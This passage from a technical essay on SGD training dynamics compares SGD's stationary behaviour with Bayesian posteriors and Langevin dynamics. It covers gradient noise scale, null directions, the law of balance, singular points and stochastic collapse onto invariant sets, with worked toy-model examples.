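Pretraining a language model is different because the preceding text rarely determines the next token (a word or piece of a word), so even the best possible model has noisy gradients. Suppose one token follows a given context 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. A perfect model predicts exactly these probabilities. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the first token's score is then $-0.3$ when the first token appears and $+0.7$ when the second does. This gradient has a mean of zero but a variance of 0.21.

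A model could remove this noise only by memorizing the text, which is difficult in large pretraining runs because the model trains on most of the data only once or a few times. As a rough guide, the linear regression result implies that 95% of the label noise would remain in the training loss at 20 tokens per parameter.

The standard measurement of gradient noise in such runs is the gradient noise scale,

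$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(C)}{\|\nabla L\|^2},$$

which is the batch size at which noise and mean gradient contribute equally to the squared length of a minibatch gradient. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, recorded it throughout more than 400 training runs. Their language models had 22 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. In the well-tuned runs, the noise scale ended between 0.5 and 1 million tokens. At a batch size of 524,288 tokens, that makes the squared noise one to two times the squared mean gradient late in training.

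Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the noise scale at checkpoints of the OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They compared it with the critical batch size, the largest batch that trains as well per token as smaller ones. In direct tests, the critical batch size levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, which probably puts it below the range that Aach and colleagues found. The two sets of models differ in training data and settings, so the results may not contradict each other, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat a million tokens as a constant across language models.

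There is a more basic problem with using these figures as evidence of a temperature. The noise scale is a ratio, and it can be large while both of its parts vanish. In the one-parameter model it equals

$$2 + \frac{s}{hw^2} .$$

Without label noise, the ratio stays at 2 while $C$ falls to zero. With label noise, substituting the stationary variance of $w$ gives $2 + 2B/(\eta h)$, about 2,560 in the running example, whether $s$ is 1 or $10^{-6}$. With many parameters, the ratio can be large even without label noise if the remaining error lies in flat directions. The image classifiers of Aach and colleagues reached noise scales of tens of thousands of images on CIFAR-10, a dataset that networks of this size can often fit completely.

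Aach and colleagues describe the noise scale as a "temperature of training", because runs that reach similar losses follow similar curves. The noise scale differs from a loss temperature, and in the one-parameter model it rises as $\eta/B$ falls, while the loss temperature falls. They see the same trend in their language models, where a learning rate too small for the batch size inflates the noise scale. Computing a loss temperature requires $\mathrm{tr}(C)$ on its own, which OpenGNS stores in a separate column for every run.

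The main evidence for a nonzero temperature in pretraining is therefore the irreducible loss, with the noise scale as weaker support. The temperature need not be constant. In the language-model runs of OpenGNS, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, which alone would lower the temperature tenfold at fixed $C$. These runs also use AdamW, so the formula for plain SGD does not apply directly. Irreducible loss keeps the total noise above zero, but parameter directions that change none of the model's predictions have no noise, however random the text is.

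## Checking for null directions: where SGD does not diffuse

Even when irreducible loss keeps the single-example gradients from vanishing, they may have no component in some directions. The posterior can be very wide in such a direction, because the data do not constrain it. SGD has no gradient noise in that direction, and a larger learning rate or a smaller batch does not add any.

### Why the noise is exactly zero

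Fix a parameter setting $\theta$ and a direction $v$. The mean outer product of single-example gradients, often called the empirical Fisher matrix, is

$$M(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla\ell_i\,\nabla\ell_i^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v^{\top}Mv = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v^{\top}\nabla\ell_i\big)^2 .$$

The last expression is a mean of squares. If it is zero, every square is zero, and no training example has a gradient along $v$. A minibatch gradient is an average of these gradients, so it has no component along $v$ either, whichever examples SGD draws. The step $-\eta\hat g$ therefore leaves the position along $v$ unchanged at any $\eta/B$. Momentum only adds up earlier gradients, so it makes no difference if $v$ was null at the earlier steps too. (Adam rescales each coordinate separately and can move along $v$ anyway.)

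The proof covers every possible minibatch, including the rare ones, and uses no Gaussian approximation or differential equation. Huang and Deng describe heavy-tailed gradient noise that produces sudden long jumps through parameter space, but the proof shows that such jumps cannot happen along $v$.

The condition $v^{\top}Cv = 0$, where $C$ is the gradient covariance, is slightly weaker than $v^{\top}Mv = 0$. Since $v^{\top}Cv = v^{\top}Mv - (v^{\top}\nabla L)^2$ is the variance of the gradient along $v$, it is zero when all examples have the same gradient along $v$, even if that gradient is nonzero. SGD then moves along $v$ without randomness. Weight decay is the usual cause, because its gradient is the same for every example.

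Null directions are common when a model has many more parameters than training examples. $M$ is a sum of $n$ rank-one matrices, one per example, so its rank is at most $n$. With 50,000 examples and a million parameters, at least 950,000 independent directions have no minibatch noise at any given $\theta$. Random crops and flips raise the limit on the rank, since each variant of an image counts as a separate example. Most of these null directions probably change as the parameters move, so a direction with no noise at one step may have some at the next. Ruling out diffusion along $v$ over a whole run requires $v$ to be null at every $\theta$ the run visits.

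### The empirical matrix and the model's Fisher matrix

A null direction of the Fisher matrix $F$, computed on the training inputs, is always free of minibatch noise. $F$ uses labels drawn from the model's predictions instead of the actual ones, so if $v^{\top}Fv = 0$, the score has no component along $v$ for any label to which the model gives positive probability. A softmax classifier gives every label positive probability, including the actual one, so $v^{\top}Mv$ is zero as well. In least-squares regression, each gradient is the residual times $\nabla f$, and $v^{\top}Fv = 0$ means that $v^{\top}\nabla f = 0$ on every training input, so $v^{\top}Mv$ is again zero.

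A direction can be null for $M$ without being null for $F$. With ten classes, each image contributes up to nine independent score vectors to $F$ but only one gradient to $M$. In the running example, the rank of $F$ can therefore be as high as 450,000, while the rank of $M$ cannot exceed 50,000. In up to 400,000 directions, then, a small move changes the predictions but leaves the loss on every actual label unchanged to first order. At an interpolating minimum, $M$ is zero in every direction, although $F$ usually is not.

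The posterior depends on how the parameters change the model's predictions, so it is wide along a null direction of $F$. It may be narrow along a direction that is null only for $M$, as it is in the steep directions of an interpolating minimum. Someone who finds no gradient noise along $v$ should therefore also compute $v^{\top}Fv$ before concluding that the loss is flat in that direction.

### Three processes in a flat valley

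The simplest valley comes from a parameter $z$ that no prediction depends on. Its posterior equals its prior at every inverse temperature, since the data carry no information about it. Under Langevin dynamics, $z$ takes a random walk whose variance after time $t$ is $2Tt$, where $T$ is the loss temperature. Under SGD, $z$ keeps its initial value. Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ turns the SGD update into

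$$z_{k+1} = (1 - \eta\gamma)\,z_k ,$$

which contracts towards zero with no spread at all.

Start both processes at $z = 1$ with the settings of the running example, and give Langevin dynamics the temperature that the isotropic formula assigns to SGD with $\sigma^2 = 1$. After 100 epochs, the mean and standard deviation of $z$ are:

| Process | No weight decay | Weight decay $5\times10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
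| Posterior | cannot be normalized | 0 ± 0.88 |
| Langevin dynamics | 1 ± 1.75 | 0.14 ± 0.87 |
| SGD | 1 ± 0 | 0.14 ± 0 |

The posterior in the last column uses the prior that corresponds to this weight decay at this temperature. Langevin dynamics has nearly reached this posterior. SGD has the same mean as Langevin dynamics but would have zero width for any choice of $\eta$ and $B$.

Independent runs may still differ a good deal in $z$ because each starts from its own random initialization. A researcher who compares final weights across seeds could mistake this spread for posterior width.

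A direction with very little noise behaves differently from one with none. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, derive the spread of the parameters directly from the discrete update. They assume that the gradient covariance is proportional to $H$ plus a small remainder $\epsilon$, and find that the variance in a nearly flat direction keeps growing with the number of steps $k$,

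$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\eta^2 k}{B}\,(h + \epsilon),$$

if the single-example covariance along that direction is $h + \epsilon$. With $h = 0$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the standard deviation after 100 epochs of the running example is 0.017, a hundredth of the Langevin value. Ignashin and colleagues report a clear separation between confined and diffusing directions in vision and language models. The formula assumes that SGD draws every minibatch independently, however. In a run with shuffled epochs, the noise in a flat direction nearly cancels within each epoch, which should suppress most of this diffusion. In an exactly null direction, $h$ and $\epsilon$ are both zero and nothing remains to suppress.

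*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* also contrasts SGD with Bayesian inference, citing earlier work in which SGD gets stuck along a degenerate direction where a Bayesian learner would not. Its own analysis covers deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. The strength of each learned feature approximately follows a Boltzmann distribution if there is label noise, and otherwise settles at a single value. These results describe products of weights. Because the analysis assumes that the layers are balanced, the results don't show how the weights spread along directions that keep those products fixed.

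### How SGD drifts along a valley

The parameter $z$ does not move because its valley is straight and has the same cross-section everywhere. In a real network, the walls of a valley are steeper in some places than in others, and noise across the valley can then push the parameters along it.

Take again the two-parameter valley of Yang, Tang and Tu, $L(x,y) = \frac{1}{2}h(x)\,y^2$, now with $h(x)$ for the curvature across it. Let the single-example gradient noise across the valley have variance $s\,h(x)$, as it does for regression with label noise of variance $s$. Near the floor, $y$ then fluctuates with variance $\eta s/(2B)$. The force along the valley is $-\frac{1}{2}h'(x)\,y^2$. It vanishes on the floor, but kicks to either side push $x$ the same way, towards lower curvature. Averaging over $y$ and multiplying by $\eta$ gives the movement per step:

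$$\Delta x \approx -\frac{\eta^2 s}{4B}\,h'(x) .$$

Moving a distance of 1 where $h' = 1$ takes $4B/(\eta^2 s)$ steps. In the running example with $s = 1$, that is 51,200 steps, or 131 epochs. The motion has almost no randomness, because the noise along $x$ is proportional to $y$ and adds variance of only order $\eta^3$ per step.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021) prove a general version in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* They assume that the minimizers form a smooth surface and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction perpendicular to it. They then let $\eta$ go to zero while running SGD for a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$, with a fixed noise distribution. In this limit the parameters stay on the surface. Any noise along the surface moves them in a random walk. Noise perpendicular to the surface no longer causes fluctuations, but it produces a steady drift along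 the surface. Correlations between the two noise components can also contribute to the drift. Escaping to another basin would take a number of steps exponential in $1/\eta$, so at small learning rates the drift happens first.

The drift depends on the shape of the noise:

- **Noise proportional to the Hessian.** The parameters follow a deterministic flow that lowers the trace of the Hessian, and the random walk is absent.
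- **Isotropic noise.** The parameters diffuse over the surface and also drift towards places where the product of the nonzero curvatures is smaller.

In the isotropic case, diffusion and drift balance at a density proportional to one over the square root of that product, as in a Gibbs distribution at low temperature. (Li and colleagues print a coefficient of $\frac{1}{2}$ for this drift, but their general theorem gives $\frac{1}{4}$, which reproduces the Gibbs distribution.) With Hessian-shaped noise, there is no diffusion along the surface to balance the drift. The drift continues until the trace can fall no further along the surface, so the final position does not fluctuate and has no temperature.

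This drift can greatly affect what a model learns. Li and colleagues analyze linear regression in which each coefficient is $u_j^2 - v_j^2$. Many pairs $(u_j, v_j)$ give the same coefficient, and the trace of the Hessian is essentially a weighted sum of $u_j^2 + v_j^2$. For a given coefficient, the smallest possible value of $u_j^2 + v_j^2$ is the coefficient's absolute value, so minimizing the trace favours solutions with a small weighted sum of absolute values, which tend to have few nonzero coefficients. If the true model has $\kappa$ nonzero coefficients out of $d$, SGD with label noise recovers it from a number of examples proportional to $\kappa\log d$, while gradient descent from a large initialization needs a number proportional to $d$.

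The label noise in this theorem is artificial. At each step, the algorithm adds a fresh random error to the label it uses, so the gradient noise persists even when the model fits the original labels exactly. In an ordinary dataset the labels are fixed, so the gradient noise vanishes once the network fits them all, and it can no longer drive the drift.

### Minibatch noise on the zero-loss surface

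Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, compare several kinds of noise on this surface. Some change the average loss. Dropout, for example, switches off random units, and the mean loss under dropout varies from one zero-loss solution to another even though the original loss does not. This produces an ordinary force along the surface. Other kinds leave the average loss unchanged up to a constant, and motion comes only from the slower, second-order effect. If $q$ is the variance of the injected noise, the number of steps before the motion becomes noticeable scales as follows:

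| Noise | Steps | For $\eta = 0.1$, $q = 0.01$ | Motion along the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | $1/(\eta q)$ | 1,000 | towards lower mean loss under dropout |
| Fresh label noise | $1/(\eta^2 q)$ | 10,000 | towards a smaller Hessian trace |
| Langevin noise | $1/(\eta^2 q)$ | 10,000 | diffusion with a drift |
| Minibatch noise | longer than both | no motion on these scales | none |

The last row holds because every point on the zero-loss surface is an interpolating minimum, where minibatch noise is zero. The limiting process therefore stays at the point that noiseless gradient descent would reach. This agrees with the collapse onto the minimizers that Wojtowytsch found.

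Shalova and colleagues prove the result for a modified algorithm that includes each example in a minibatch independently, so the batch size varies. This is unlikely to matter, since the gradients vanish however the batch is drawn. A more serious restriction is that the proof applies only in the limit of small learning rates, whereas a run with $\eta = 0.1$ can move a considerable distance along the valley before its loss gets close to zero. They also show that combining minibatches with dropout or label noise leaves the form of the drift unchanged, so a run that uses dropout may keep moving after its minibatch noise vanishes.

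### The law of balance

For the model $f = abx$ with squared error, one can calculate the drift exactly. All points with the same product $ab$ give the same function, so the valley is a hyperbola, with tangent direction $(a, -b)$ at the point $(a, b)$. Every gradient is a multiple of $(b, a)$, and its dot product with the tangent is zero because $ab - ba = 0$. The tangent is therefore a null direction of both $F$ and $M$ at every point.

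Let $\hat g$ be the minibatch average of $(abx - y)x$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $ab$. One step of SGD gives

$$a' = a - \eta b\,\hat g, \qquad b' = b - \eta a\,\hat g .$$

Squaring and subtracting, the terms in $ab\,\hat g$ cancel, which leaves

$$a'^2 - b'^2 = \big(1 - \eta^2\hat g^2\big)\,(a^2 - b^2) .$$

Each step shrinks the imbalance $a^2 - b^2$ a little, whatever the sign of $\hat g$. The step is perpendicular to the valley's tangent, but because the valley curves, a step away from the valley and the return to it do not quite cancel.

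Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the continuous-time version and call it the law of balance. Near the minimum, the mean of $\hat g$ is small and its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(g)/B$, where $g$ is the single-example derivative. The imbalance then decays as

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = -\frac{\eta}{B}\,\mathrm{Var}(g)\,(a^2 - b^2) .$$

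This happens over about $B/\eta^2$ steps, the same order in $\eta$ as the drift that Li and colleagues describe. The two results agree here because the trace of the Hessian is $a^2 + b^2$ for inputs of mean square 1, and along the hyperbola this is smallest where $|a| = |b|$.

Suppose the true product is 1, the label noise has variance 1, and the run starts at $a = 2$, $b = 0.5$. With the settings of the running example, the imbalance falls by about 3% per epoch, and after 100 epochs both weights are within about 5% of 1. Ziyin and colleagues simulated this model with three algorithms. Noiseless gradient descent at a small learning rate conserved the imbalance. Adding isotropic noise to gradient descent made the imbalance wander further and further, while SGD drove it to zero.

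In the stationary state, SGD satisfies $a^2 = b^2$ exactly, and only the product $ab$ fluctuates. Its distribution therefore lies on a curve, and every tempered posterior assigns that curve probability zero. The KL divergence from any such posterior is infinite, so no $\beta$ fits, even though a temperature may describe the distribution of $ab$ alone well.

Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ adds $2\gamma$ to the decay rate. With $\gamma = 5\times10^{-4}$, weight decay contributes 0.001 per unit of time in the running example, and the noise contributes 0.0008. Balanced weights are therefore poor evidence of gradient noise in a run that uses weight decay.

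The law extends to any loss that stays the same when one group of weights is multiplied by a factor and another is divided by it. ReLU networks have one such symmetry for every hidden unit. In general, the gradient noise summed over each group becomes equal, but the weights themselves may not. In the same paper's experiment with a two-layer ReLU network trained on synthetic data, the noise in the two layers balanced exactly, but the weight norms balanced only approximately.

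In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that for a broad class of symmetries, each valley has a single balance point, possibly at infinity, that does not depend on the initialization. In two-layer linear networks, this point can be sharper or flatter than the solution gradient descent finds, depending on the data. This contradicts the common claim that gradient noise always favours flat minima. The flattening that Li and colleagues proved requires noise proportional to the Hessian.

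All of this requires some gradient noise to remain. If the model $abx$ fits every label exactly, $\hat g$ is zero on the whole valley, and the imbalance stays at the value it had when SGD reached the valley. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge this exception but consider it irrelevant to large language models, which have far more training text than they can fit. For image classifiers, an exact fit is closer to the usual case.

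### Langevin dynamics and the pull towards singular points

These results for smooth valleys exclude the places where valleys cross, such as the origin in the model $abx$ when the true function is zero. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies what happens there under isotropic noise. He considers

$$dX = -\beta\nabla V(X)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW$$

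for large $\beta$, where $V$ is a nonnegative loss with a convergent power series around every point. (This $\beta$ is the inverse of the loss temperature, without the factor $n$.) The process stays close to the set where $V = 0$. Larsson divides this set into strata, each made up of points with the same local learning coefficient $\lambda$ and the same power of the logarithm in the volume formula. Points with lower $\lambda$ belong to deeper, more singular strata.

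His main example has two parameters:

$$V(x_1, x_2) = x_1^{2k_1}\,x_2^{2k_2} .$$

The zero set consists of the two axes. On the $x_1$-axis away from the origin, the loss rises as $x_2^{2k_2}$, so $\lambda = 1/(2k_2)$. On the $x_2$-axis, $\lambda = 1/(2k_1)$.

Suppose the process starts on the $x_1$-axis. The coordinate $x_2$ fluctuates quickly and settles into a Gibbs distribution for the current value of $x_1$. Under that distribution, the average of $\beta V$ is $\lambda = 1/(2k_2)$, wherever on the axis the process is. The force on $x_1$ is $-\beta\,\partial V/\partial x_1 = -2k_1\beta V/x_1$, and substituting the average gives

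$$dx_1 \approx -\frac{k_1}{k_2}\,\frac{1}{x_1}\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW .$$

This is a Bessel process, a random walk with a force inversely proportional to the distance from the origin. Here the force points inward and becomes infinitely strong at the origin.

If $k_1 > k_2$, the process reaches the origin, moves onto the $x_2$-axis and never returns to the $x_1$-axis. The $x_2$-axis has the lower $\lambda$, and the pull towards the origin is weak enough there for the process to keep moving along it. If $k_1 = k_2$, the process stops at the origin. Both outcomes are permanent only in the limit, since at any positive temperature the noise can carry the parameters away again.

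For $k_1 = 2$ and $k_2 = 1$, the mean time to reach the origin from a distance of 1 is $\frac{1}{2}$ in Larsson's units. At the loss temperature of the running example with $\sigma^2 = 1$, that is 12,800 steps, or 33 epochs. The effect could therefore matter within an ordinary training run if the noise were isotropic.

For general $V$, Larsson derives a candidate evolution on each stratum. The process moves within one stratum until it hits a deeper one, where it continues. He does not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to this evolution, and he leaves open how to join the pieces on different strata into a single process. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero along each stratum. The theory does not cover ReLU networks, because their losses are not analytic.

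Larsson suggests in his abstract that the result may explain why stochastic gradient methods prefer singular solutions that generalize well. But the theorem covers only isotropic noise, and he states that his methods do not immediately extend to noise whose covariance equals the Hessian.

The model $abx$ shows how much this restriction matters. Suppose the true function is zero, the label noise has variance 1, and the parameters are at $a = 0$ and $b > 0$, where the gradient covariance does equal the Hessian. At the loss temperature $T = \eta/(2B)$, Langevin dynamics pulls $b$ towards the origin at an average speed of $T/b$, while SGD pulls it at a speed of $Tb$, by the law of balance. At $b = 1$, both speeds are 0.0004 per unit of time. At $b = 0.1$, Langevin dynamics pulls ten times faster than that, while SGD pulls ten times slower because its noise fades as $b$ approaches the singular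 point.

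## Checking for singular points: noise that fades on approach

In the model $abx$, gradient noise fades near the singular point even though the labels are noisy. A one-parameter model shows how this can leave SGD with only one stationary distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point.

### The model $w^k x$

Let the prediction be

$$f(x) = w^k x,$$

with standard normal inputs and labels $y$ that are pure noise. In this section $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the labels. The best parameter is $w = 0$, and up to a constant the mean loss is $\frac{1}{2}w^{2k}$. The gradient on one example is

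$$k\,w^{k-1}\,x\,(w^k x - y),$$

so near $w = 0$ its variance is

$$C(w) \approx k^2\sigma^2\,w^{2k-2}.$$

For $k = 1$, the variance of the gradient noise is the constant $\sigma^2$. For $k \ge 2$, it falls to zero at the minimum, because the output stops responding to $w$ there and every single-example gradient vanishes whatever the label. The Fisher matrix, here the single number $k^2w^{2k-2}$, vanishes at the same place for the same reason. The loss at the minimum is still $\sigma^2/2$, so the model does not interpolate the data.

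Huang and Deng note that fresh label noise at every step can keep SGD moving at zero loss, but it would not do so at $w = 0$, where the factor $w^{k-1}$ makes its gradients zero too.

With $L' = kw^{2k-1}$, the zero-flow condition used earlier for one-parameter regression gives

$$\frac{d}{dw}\log(Cp) = -\frac{2B}{\eta}\,\frac{L'}{C} = -\frac{2B}{\eta}\,\frac{w}{k\sigma^2},$$

and therefore

$$p(w) \propto |w|^{-(2k-2)}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{B\,w^2}{\eta k\sigma^2}\right).$$

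For $k = 1$ this is the familiar Gaussian with variance $\eta\sigma^2/(2B)$. For $k \ge 2$ the power of $|w|$ has infinite area near zero, so the formula is not a probability density for any $\eta$ and $B$. The posterior for the same loss is proportional to $e^{-nw^{2k}/2}$, which has a finite width for every $k$. With $\sigma = 1$ and the settings of the running example:

| $k$ | Learning coefficient $\lambda$ | Posterior standard deviation | Stationary standard deviation under SGD |
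|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.0045 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0.10 | 0 |

The posterior gets wider as the minimum becomes more degenerate, while SGD's distribution goes from being too wide to being concentrated at a single point. A standard boundary test for one-dimensional diffusions confirms the zeros in the last column. For every $k \ge 2$, $w$ converges to 0 with probability 1 but never reaches it in finite time.

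### Absorption that looks like standing still

The convergence can be extremely slow. For $k = 2$, one step of SGD is

$$w' = w\,\big(1 + 2\eta\,\overline{xy} - 2\eta\,\overline{x^2}\,w^2\big),$$

where the bars are minibatch averages. When $w$ is small the last term is negligible, and each step multiplies $w$ by a random factor close to 1. The logarithm of this factor has standard deviation $2\eta\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. Its mean is slightly negative, $-2\eta^2\sigma^2/B$, because a 1% rise followed by a 1% fall leaves $w$ a little lower than it started.

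With $\eta = 0.01$, $B = 20$ and $\sigma = 1$, noise alone lowers $\log w$ by 0.00001 per step on average, so the median of $w$ takes about 69,000 steps to halve. The random change in each step is much larger, at 0.0045, and hides the decline until about $B/(\eta^2\sigma^2) = 200{,}000$ steps have passed. Before noise matters, the ordinary gradient has to bring $w$ down to 0.022, which takes another 50,000 steps from a start of order 1. A plot of the first 5,000 steps would show $w$ dropping to about 0.07 and apparently levelling off.

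Averaging over random seeds makes the decline harder to see. Noise alone leaves the mean of $w$ across runs unchanged, because a few runs with large $w$ offset the many in which $w$ shrinks. The median of $w$, or the mean of $\log w$, shows the absorption.

For $k = 3$, the relative size of each kick is proportional to $w$. At $w = 0.1$ and the same settings, the noise takes about two million steps to change $w$ by a factor of order 1, and even longer as $w$ falls, so in practice $w$ barely moves.

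### Experiments on toy landscapes

The Alignment Forum post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer, 2024) compares SGD with Bayesian posteriors on landscapes of this kind. The models have the form $f(x) = Q(w)x$, where $Q$ is a polynomial in one or two parameters. The labels are standard normal noise, and the loss is proportional to $Q^2$, up to an additive constant. The stated settings are a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 20.

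| Landscape | Loss | Runs and steps | Where SGD went | Where the posterior concentrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp well and flat well | $(w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4$ | 10,000 runs, 500 steps | nearly always the flat well | the flat well |
| Two flat wells | $(w+w_0)^4(w-w_0)^6$ | — | the well it started in | the flatter well, at $w_0$ |
| Valley with curved walls | $w_1^2\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2$ | 1,000 runs, 5,000 steps | slowly along the valley towards the origin | the origin |
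| Valley with flat walls | $w_1^4\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2$ | 1,000 runs, 5,000 steps | into the valley, then no further | the origin |

Both valleys run along the line $w_1 = 0$. With curved walls, the gradient of $Q$ on this line is $(w_2^2, 0)$, so noise keeps pushing the parameters off the line sideways. The resulting path, which Corlouer describes as a zigzag, is the drift along a valley derived in the section on null directions. The formula given there puts its speed at $5\times10^{-6}\,w_2^3$ per step. Moving from $w_2 = 1$ to $w_2 = 0.5$ would take 300,000 steps, which fits the post's observation that runs approach the origin without reaching it. (Its plots of distance against time use momentum, which speeds up the drift.)

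With flat walls, the gradient of $Q$ is zero everywhere on the line. Near the line, motion across the valley follows the $k = 2$ example, with steps proportional to $w_1$. Steps along the valley are proportional to $w_1^2$, so they vanish sooner. The distance to the origin stayed constant in these runs, although no barrier separates the line from the origin.

In this last landscape, however, the posterior favors the origin only weakly. The value of $\lambda$ is $1/4$ both at the origin and along the rest of the line, although the post calls the origin more degenerate, and the origin gains only a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the volume formula. With 5,000 samples, after integrating across the valley, the posterior is about 2.8 times as dense at the origin as at a distance of 1. Doubling that ratio would take 256 times as much data. The posterior favors the origin much more strongly in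 the valley with curved walls, where $\lambda$ drops from $1/2$ to $1/3$ at the origin, and there SGD at least moves in the direction the posterior favors.

SGD escapes the sharp well by a different mechanism from a hot Bayesian sampler, although the escapes look similar and the fraction of runs still in the well decayed exponentially. At the top of the barrier, $Q' = 0$, so every single-example gradient is zero there. A continuous path with this noise can never cross such a point, so SGD can get past it only by jumping over it in a single step.

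The curvature of the sharp well supports this reading. At $w_0 = 1.8$ it is 168 for the post's half-squared loss, or 336 with the extra factor of 2 in its gradient formula. SGD becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta = 200$. With the doubled gradient, the curvature reaches that limit at $w_0 \approx 1.58$, close to the value of about 1.6 above which the post reports escapes. The post also reports a minimum learning rate of about 0.007, only a small effect of batch size, and easier escapes from sharper wells even though their barriers are higher. These results look more like the effect of steps too long for the well than like thermal escape.

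Corlouer acknowledges that landscapes with one or two parameters are far from neural networks, and that the models are linear in their inputs and use synthetic Gaussian data. The runs are also too short to show whether SGD has stopped or is still being drawn toward a singular point. Those with a stated length last at most 5,000 steps, while noise at these settings needs 200,000 steps to produce a clear decline in the $k = 2$ model.

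### Invariant sets in neural networks

Real networks contain many places like $w = 0$. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, define an invariant set as a set of parameters that SGD cannot leave once it is inside, for any learning rate, batch size or sequence of minibatches. An interpolating minimum is one example. Two other kinds come from the architecture:

- **Vanished units.** The incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights of a hidden unit are all zero. If the activation function is zero at zero, as ReLU, GELU and tanh are, no example has a gradient on any of these parameters.
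- **Identical units.** Two hidden units in the same layer have the same incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. Every example gives both units the same gradient, so they stay identical.

A layer of 512 units has 512 invariant sets in which one unit has vanished and 130,816 in which two units are identical. Both kinds come from reflection symmetries of the loss, such as swapping two units. At any point in one of these sets, the gradient has no component perpendicular to the set.

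The noise across an invariant set is zero on the set and grows with distance from it, as in the $k = 2$ example. That example is equivalent to a single linear unit with prediction $abx$ once label noise has equalized the two weights. When $a = b = w$, the prediction is $w^2x$, and the update matches that of the $k = 2$ model apart from a factor of 2 in the learning rate.

### When noise overcomes the gradient

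So far the labels have been unrelated to the inputs. Now let $\rho$ be the mean of $xy$ over the training set, which measures how strongly the labels correlate with the inputs. For $k = 2$ the loss becomes $\frac{1}{2}w^4 - \rho w^2$ up to a constant. If $\rho$ is positive, the minima lie at $w = \pm\sqrt{\rho}$, and $w = 0$ is a local maximum.

Near an invariant point at zero in one dimension, Chen and colleagues expand the loss and the diffusion strength $D(\theta) = \frac{\eta}{2B}C(\theta)$ to second order. This gives

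$$d\theta \approx -L''(0)\,\theta\,dt + \sqrt{D''(0)}\;\theta\,dW .$$

Taking logarithms adds a correction of minus half the squared noise, for the same reason that a 1% rise and a 1% fall do not cancel:

$$d\log\theta = -\Big(L''(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}D''(0)\Big)dt + \sqrt{D''(0)}\;dW .$$

The point attracts SGD if

$$L''(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}D''(0) > 0,$$

and does not if the sum is negative. The theorem assumes $D''(0) > 0$, so it covers $k = 2$ but not $k \ge 3$, where the noise vanishes faster. Because $D''$ is never negative at such a point, noise can only help the attraction, and enough of it makes SGD converge to a local maximum of the loss. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) had already found this in one-dimensional examples. In its continuous-time analysis, convergence to the maximum occurs when minibatch noise dominates the gradient.

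In the $k = 2$ model, $L''(0) = -2\rho$ and $\frac{1}{2}D''(0) = 2\eta\sigma^2/B$, so SGD collapses to zero when

$$\rho < \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}.$$

The stationary density, where it exists, is

$$p(w) \propto |w|^{\rho B/(\eta\sigma^2)\,-\,2}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{B\,w^2}{2\eta\sigma^2}\right).$$

In the running example with $\sigma = 1$, the threshold is $\rho = 0.00078$. At $\rho = 0.01$, the density has two peaks near $\pm 0.092$, slightly inside the minima at $\pm 0.1$. At $\rho = 0.001$, the density still has finite area but is highest at the origin. At $\rho = 0.0005$, the area is infinite and the run collapses to the origin, although gradient descent would leave the origin and settle at $\pm 0.022$.

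The ratio $\eta/B$ therefore does not behave like a temperature here. Raising the temperature widens a Gibbs distribution, whereas raising $\eta/B$ in this model moves the peaks inward and, past the threshold, reduces the width to zero. Ziyin and colleagues report related phase transitions in a solvable linear model with width and depth. They also report memory effects and a loss of ergodicity, meaning that a single long run may not visit every region covered by the distribution across runs.

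Even when the labels are random, chance correlations in a finite training set make $\rho$ vary between datasets with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For 50,000 examples that is 0.0045, several times the threshold. SGD would then collapse on about 57% of such datasets and fit the accidental correlation on the rest. On about 7% of all the datasets, it would collapse onto a local maximum. Shuffling the examples each epoch does not prevent collapse. The first-order noise in $\log w$ cancels over an epoch, but the squared terms all lower $\log w$, so they add up. If $\rho$ is zero and $w$ is already small, they reduce $w$ by about 6% per epoch in the running example.

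Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on a double well, $\frac{1}{4}(\theta^2-\mu)^2$ with noise $\zeta\theta$, where collapse should begin at $\zeta = \sqrt{2\mu}$. They simulated 10,000 paths at each of 50 noise levels for up to 80,000 steps. The fraction that ended within $10^{-15}$ of the origin rose sharply at the predicted noise level. In more than one dimension, they proved only a sufficient condition, because a set can attract along some directions and repel along others.

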